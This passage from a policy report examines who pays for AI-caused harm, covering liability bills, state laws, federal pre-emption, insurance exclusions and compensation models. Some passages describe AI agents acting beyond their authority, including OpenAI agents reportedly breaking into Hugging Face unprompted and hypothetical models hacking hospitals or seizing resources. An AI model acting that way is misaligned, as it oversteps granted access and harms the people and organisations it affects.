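| **RISE Act** | Professionals, where the developer has immunity | Errors in professional services | Recklessness, to defeat a developer's immunity | Immunity below that standard | Introduced, not passed |
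| **Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill** | Frontier developers | Catastrophes above the thresholds | The catastrophe and causation | No cap on damages | Template for states |

### The case for and against developer-only strict liability

The institute's best argument is that victims can't see how a developer designed, trained and tested its model, so requiring them to prove carelessness may protect the developers that are hardest to investigate. The EU addresses this by ordering disclosure and presuming what remains too difficult to prove. This approach keeps the requirement of a defect and still involves a long technical dispute. Strict liability would avoid most of the dispute about the developer's conduct, but not the dispute about causation.

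The institute also argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. Its bill would void any contract that made such a company reimburse a frontier developer. That argument is a good reason to stop developers from passing on the cost of their own mistakes, but a weaker reason to stop them from charging a customer, such as a hospital, for mistakes the customer made.

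Pearson (2026) makes a related argument that users should be shielded from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This applies to a person whose ordinary request produces a highly unusual result, but not to the bank, which could understand what permission to delete records meant without understanding the model.

Making only developers liable, as Trout proposes, could lead deployers to take less care. The institute's bill partly avoids this problem by exempting deployers from strict liability but leaving them open to negligence claims under other laws. But victims would usually sue the developer first because they would have less to prove and could collect more money. A careless deployer, such as a hospital, might then never pay unless the developer could recover part of the award from it under ordinary state law. A clear right to recover a share from careless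 deployers would fix this without delaying victims' compensation.

Strict liability may also improve safety less than its supporters expect. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that it would make many AI systems safer, because companies would turn to insurers that can't measure the risk well. Their argument weakens the case for strict liability as a deterrent, but not as a way to compensate victims. The institute's bill doesn't require insurance, so a frontier developer could owe $100 billion and have far less to pay it with.

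Ramakrishnan proposes a less drastic option. Courts would let a negligence case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people could expect. He would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. If a model broke into a hospital on its own, these changes would make carelessness easier to prove and loosen the limit on recovering economic losses. They would help less if a criminal directed the attack, which is also when strict liability is most controversial.

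### State laws and proposals to limit liability

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but it doesn't make them compensate anyone. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents above its catastrophic threshold. That is 0.1% of a $1 billion loss, and the money goes to the state. The limit applies only to penalties under SB 53, so victims can still sue for their full losses under tort law.

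The low penalty was deliberate. An earlier bill, SB 1047, focused more on liability, and California's governor vetoed it in 2024. While that bill was pending, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI argued that California should go further and make developers pay for catastrophes even if the state could not prove their safety plans inadequate. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer SB 53's approach because mandatory reports would give regulators and insurers better data.

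California has changed liability law more directly through AB 316, in force since January 2026. It stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives a mistaken diagnosis and a defamatory statement as examples. Defendants therefore cannot shift blame to the AI system and leave its share of the liability with no one, but they keep other defences. The developer in the ransomware example could still argue that the criminals broke the chain of causation.

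In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Its thresholds for catastrophic harm included 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, close to those in the Future of Life Institute's bill. SB 3444 would have made compensation harder to win above its thresholds, the opposite of what the institute proposes. Victims could have sued over ordinary carelessness after a smaller accident but not after a catastrophe, which is hard to justify as a way either to compensate victims or to deter harm.

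### How federal law could override state claims

Most American tort law is state law, so Congress could change who pays by overriding it, without creating a federal liability rule. A valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it or that Congress meant it to replace.

The proposals differ greatly in how they would treat state law. The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum and let states give victims stronger protection. The RISE Act would block state claims whenever a developer qualified for immunity. Blackburn's draft would override some conflicting state rules but preserve general law, including the common law.

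The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that its sponsors wanted comments before introducing it. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the override would expire after three years, and the draft would preserve product liability claims, other common-law remedies and state laws on the use of AI systems.

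If a state adopted the institute's strict liability bill, developers and victims could dispute whether it regulates AI development. Developers would argue that it does, because it declares AI development abnormally dangerous. Victims would answer that it only adds a remedy to the common law. The bill's wording, that the activity is dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", helps the victims but may not be enough for them to win.

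A federal law that preserves the right to sue may still block some lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that federal safety rules blocked a claim over a car without an airbag, although the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The regulator had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the claim would have taken that choice away. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over a drug warning that the federal regulator had approved. A developer that had passed a federal AI audit would argue that a claim against it resembled *Geier* rather than *Wyeth*. Much would depend on whether the audit standard set a minimum or deliberately balanced safety against innovation.

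In September 2026, senators discussed a broader override of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would replace those laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

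A duty of care that only the government can enforce would prevent some harm but compensate nobody. If the law creating it also broadly overrode state law, victims could be worse off than they are now. Who pays may therefore depend more on the wording about private lawsuits than on the wording of the duty itself.

### Which harms the rules reach

The table shows what each text would do for victims of the three kinds of harm. The texts concentrate on event harm. Some also cover mass individual harm, but separate laws still govern most discrimination. None would compensate a society for lost trust or concentrated power, because each liability rule requires a particular injury and SB 53's penalties go to the state.

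| Text | Event harm | Mass individual harm | Diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Deaths, injuries and private property, but not companies' losses | Injuries and private property or data, but not discrimination or privacy alone | No |
| **Withdrawn AI Liability Directive** | Would have made fault-based claims easier to prove | Would have helped with discrimination as well | No |
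| **AI LEAD Act** | Yes, if a product is defective | Yes, including through class actions | No |
| **Hawley–Murphy bill** | Hacking by agents only | Only where agents hack many victims | No |
| **CLAIM Act** | Yes, if an agent causes the harm | Possibly, for injuries by agents | No |
| **RISE Act** | Removes some claims against developers | Removes some claims against developers | No effect |
| **Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill** | Yes, above the thresholds | Deaths, injuries and property damage, if the yearly total is high enough | No |
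| **California's SB 53** | Penalties, but no compensation | No | No |
| **California's AB 316** | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Removes the same defence | No, because a claimant still needs an injury |

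## What insurers and earlier compensation schemes show

Few of these laws and bills do much to ensure that victims are compensated if the developer is bankrupt. Insurers, competitors, investors or taxpayers could pay instead, and other dangerous industries have tried most of these options.

### The new AI exclusions

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays claims for injuries, property damage and some harm to reputation. Many current policies don't mention AI, so they cover such harm by default when AI causes it, which insurers call "silent coverage". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. Insurers hadn't charged for that risk and mostly couldn't see it.

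Insurers have begun to remove cover for harm caused by generative AI. Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, made exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms. The broader one removes cover for both physical injury and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. The narrower one removes only advertising injury, so the policy would still cover physical injury caused by a faulty AI system.

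*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI risks but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusions. The filings therefore don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

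The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed the broadest wording, which would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A hospital could then lose its cover for a patient's claim because the patient's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, and the patient could lose the insurance payout.

Silent coverage is not dependable either. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, in Insurance Business, explains that most cyber policies pay only if an unauthorised person breaks in or a human attacker deploys malicious code. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them, so Hugging Face's policy may not cover the breach. Hugging Face has not disclosed a claim. According to CSIS, it asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

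### New policies and their limits

Some insurers see a market in the AI risks that others are dropping. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Its subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. Armilla, a specialist backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million to customers that pass its safety standard.

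*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers are specialising, some in models' loss of accuracy and others in false output, deepfakes or intellectual property. The comparison relies on public materials, including marketing, so it is a more reliable guide to what insurers advertise than to what they would pay.

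The limits are low for large-scale harm. In the ransomware example, the hospitals and the laboratory lost $82 million, so a $50 million policy would leave $32 million unpaid even if the developer owed all of it. Frontier developers can buy more, but OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks reportedly stops at $300 million, a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, an insurer that a business owns to insure itself. A captive sets money aside for claims, but most of that money is still the developer's own.

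Contracts shift part of the remaining risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If the bank in the deletion example had paid $200,000 in fees over that period, it could recover at most $200,000 of a $10 million loss. The limit doesn't bind the bank's customers, who never signed the contract, but they may have no claim against the developer.

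### Why losses from one model are hard to insure

Insurance works by pooling losses that happen independently. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a faulty AI agent. If their agents fail independently, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and the chance of more than twenty claims in a year is below 0.2%. If all the agents use one model and fail together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. An insurer that collected $15 million a year in premiums would do well in the first case but could go bankrupt in the second.

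Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues consider this the only AI risk that is clearly a new kind of problem for insurers, and regard most of the others as familiar risks in a new form.

The Geneva Association's *Nine in ten businesses show interest in insurance cover for Gen AI* (2025) reports widespread interest among 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed in six countries. The association, an insurance industry think tank, names three main obstacles to providing that cover. The worst possible losses are too large, average losses are high, and customers know far more about their AI systems than insurers do. The size of a typical loss is also hard to estimate. A chatbot that invented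 a refund policy cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while a solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false AI-written search summary.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses deploy, and that most companies building on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it would do little about the deletion flaw, because the bank would have no reason to switch models until the records were gone.

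For now, the same report advises insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model. The bank's policy would then cover its mistake in giving the agent too many permissions, but not the model flaw that affected 3,000 companies at once. The exclusion is a sensible way to keep insurers solvent, but it removes the systemic risk from the policy. It could also lead to a dispute over every claim, because the bank and its insurer would need detailed logs to establish which mistake caused the loss.

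Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If nobody can sue an AI developer over a decline in trust in news, the developer has no liability for that harm to insure.

### The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Electric utilities wouldn't build plants without more cover than private insurers would provide. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065.

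Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear plant operator buys private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute to a second layer of coverage, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts at about $13 billion. They contribute after the accident, so the money is not set aside in advance. Liability is capped at the total of the two layers. Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate victims for damage above the cap, which is a weaker promise than an insurance policy.

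The Act also channels claims towards one source of money, the operator's cover, which pays even if a supplier caused the accident. Victims therefore don't have to work out which company was at fault, and after a serious enough accident they don't have to prove carelessness either.

| Feature | What it does in nuclear power | How well it would suit AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Channelling** | Victims claim from the operator's cover, whoever caused the accident | Well for victims, but it could make the other companies less careful |
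| **No proof of carelessness** | Speeds up payment after a major accident | Well for an event with a clear cause, poorly for gradual harm |
| **Pooled payments** | Spreads a large loss across the industry | Less well, because there are so few frontier developers |
| **Cap on liability** | Makes the risk small enough to insure | It would make AI easier to insure, but developers would have less reason to prevent the largest losses |
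| **Public backstop** | Offers victims a further source of money | It could work, but the law would have to define an AI catastrophe |

Channelling is hard to copy for AI. The Act makes the company that runs the reactor liable, not the one that designed it. The closest equivalent in AI is the deployer, so a literal copy would make the bank liable for the deletion flaw. Proposals for AI usually place liability on the developer instead, which suits a flaw in the model better than a mistake by the bank.

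The pool would also be small. If the five developers usually considered the leaders shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion. They could probably pay that but would struggle with a much larger bill.

Another difference, according to CSIS, is that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one federal regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes with no shared regulator. A nuclear accident happens at a single plant, and the regulator can see that a reactor has melted down. With AI, officials might spend months establishing that 3,000 separate database failures were one event.

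The Act's record is encouraging but limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits it with helping the industry grow and says it has earned the government a modest net profit. But no accident has led to claims large enough to reach the second layer, not even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The government has not yet had to pay for a catastrophe, so its profit is little evidence of whether it charged enough for the risk.

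### The vaccine injury fund

The US vaccine injury programme is a closer match than nuclear insurance for AI harms that affect many people individually. It deals with many separate injuries that are hard to trace to a cause, while nuclear insurance is designed for one enormous accident. Congress created the programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines.

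An excise tax on every dose pays for the US vaccine injury compensation programme. An injured person claims against the government and doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective. If the injury appears on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, though the government can rebut this. Claimants must normally go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer, and the law restricts what they can sue for afterwards.

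Hilbert suggests the vaccine injury compensation programme as one model for AI harms whose cause is uncertain. Roughly 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert sees such a fund as supplementing fault-based liability, not replacing it.

The bias in the recruitment software cost 10,000 applicants $6 million in wages, but nobody could say which 150 of them would have got a job. A fund could still compensate them. If employers used the software to screen 12 million applications that year, a tax of 50 cents on each would raise $6 million, enough to pay every affected applicant $600. Nobody would have to decide who would have been hired, and applicants would not need to find a lawyer willing to take the case.

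Other parts of the programme would be hard to reproduce for AI. Doctors record who received which vaccine and when, and researchers can study the same product in millions of people. But a rejected applicant may not know that a model scored the application, and the developer may have replaced that model before anyone detects the bias. An official list of AI injuries would need constant revision and would work best for harms that researchers can measure by comparing groups, such as discrimination.

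Manufacturers also pay the same tax however careful they are. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers national compensation funds the form of insurance that most encourages carelessness. His example is the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. He argues that such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Vaccines meet that condition because a regulator must approve each one before it can be sold. Neither the EU nor the United States requires similar approval for general-purpose models. A fund that also shielded AI developers from lawsuits could compensate victims while removing one of the main reasons to prevent their injuries. Congress could avoid this by preserving the right to sue or by letting the fund recover its payments from careless companies.

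### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Unlike a flat tax, an insurance premium can be higher for careless companies. Whether insurers achieve this in practice is disputed.

Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Insurers usually assessed a company's security with a long questionnaire, which missed important details such as how the company had configured its safeguards. They then set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on its premium. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Insurers were also poor at forecasting. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

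The lawyers insurers hired after a cyberattack sometimes kept them from learning from the loss. Some lawyers didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a claimant might use it in court, so insurers often lacked the evidence to tell which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect much the same with AI, and think insurers will reduce their clients' legal exposure more than the danger to other people. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and visible enough to produce good data.

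Trout accepts that insurers often fail in this way. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. The evidence he collects is mixed. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. In one American study, drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average.

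Trout's best example is again nuclear power. The specialist company that insures American plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what the engineers find. Trout concludes that insurers do most for safety when they have a few large customers, when a single loss could ruin them, and when they specialise in one industry or are owned by their policyholders. Strict liability also helps, because it leaves less to gain from skilled legal defence. He proposes requiring frontier developers to carry insurance, and would not let them meet that requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

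The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schwarcz and Wolff's account is the better guide to insurers with thousands of small customers like the bank, because they can't afford to study each customer's AI agent. An insurer with only five customers, each of which could cost it billions, has good reason to send in engineers.

Even so, the nuclear example may overstate how much insurers improve safety. American plants also answer to a strict public regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety is due to insurance. AI also changes faster than reactors do, with developers releasing new models every few months. Trout himself finds that insurers misprice risks nobody has anticipated, such as the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. He works for AIUC, which would benefit from an insurance requirement, although he states that it did not fund the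 research.

Better information would help on either view. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers can rely on the results. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the checkers would need a public licence and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed checker.

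### Catastrophe bonds

Even a well-informed insurer may not have enough money to cover the largest disasters. Insurers that cover hurricane and earthquake damage raise some of this money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put their money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the losses. Because the fund already holds the full amount, payment doesn't depend on whether the investors still have money after the disaster.

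AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue such bonds themselves. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and those with worse ratings would pay more interest. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand four to six times that amount on top, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

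At its initial size, the fund would cover the ransomware attack several times over but no more than 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. Larger bonds would be expensive. At the same multiples, investors would want 5% to 7% a year, or $5 billion to $7 billion, to cover the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster with a 1% chance. A disaster of that size would also drive down AI companies' share prices, and many investors would lose money on both their bonds and their shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time, which might make the bonds more attractive to hedge funds than to pension funds.

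The bonds would also need a clear trigger. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of resources, is faster, but it might release the money when nobody has been hurt or fail to release it when many people have. AI Frontiers considers combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court confirms liability before anyone receives it. Victims of diffuse harm would get nothing under that design.

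According to AI Frontiers, a lack of buyers for AI catastrophe bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers assume. But it might mean only that investors can't understand the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly argues that someone must inspect developers and measure the danger before investors can price it. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, which suggests that they will supplement other sources of money for AI harm more than replace them.

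### A layered federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses that insurers and investors cannot cover. A developer's private insurance would pay first, then an industry-funded pool, and then the government. CSIS mentions about $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions for the second, though it considers the order of the layers more important than the figures.

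Supporters of a government backstop argue that without one, insurers may leave the market all at once. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and construction projects stalled because lenders required cover that developers could no longer buy. Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, and insurers returned. Supporters also argue that the government will end up paying for a large enough disaster in any case, and that if it commits in advance, it can demand safety measures or fees in return.

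The main objection to a backstop is that it subsidises risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. CSIS accepts the objection and prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays before taxpayers do.

That reduces the subsidy but doesn't remove it. If the first layer is $500 million, the industry pool is $20 billion and the disaster costs $100 billion, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion. The precaution in the earlier example cost $300 million and halved a 1% chance of the disaster. It would save insurers and the industry about $100 million in expected losses and save taxpayers about $400 million. The industry would still have too little reason to take it, just as a judgment-proof developer does. To fix this, the government would have to charge for its layer and lower the charge for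 developers that take precautions, which requires the same inspections a good insurer would carry out.

The backstop is easier to justify as a way to compensate victims. Without it, the people and businesses that suffered the loss would bear most of the $79.5 billion. Shared residual liability would shift more of that to the developer's competitors, but only as much as they could pay.

Congress would also have to decide in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how to add up the losses and who certifies the event. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute ended in a settlement. Victims of an AI disaster could face a similar wait if the law left the definition to the courts.

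Some experts doubt that AI needs a backstop. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free guarantee can affect behaviour even if it never pays out. Investors might lend more cheaply to a reckless developer, and insurers might inspect it less closely, because both would expect taxpayers to cover the worst losses.
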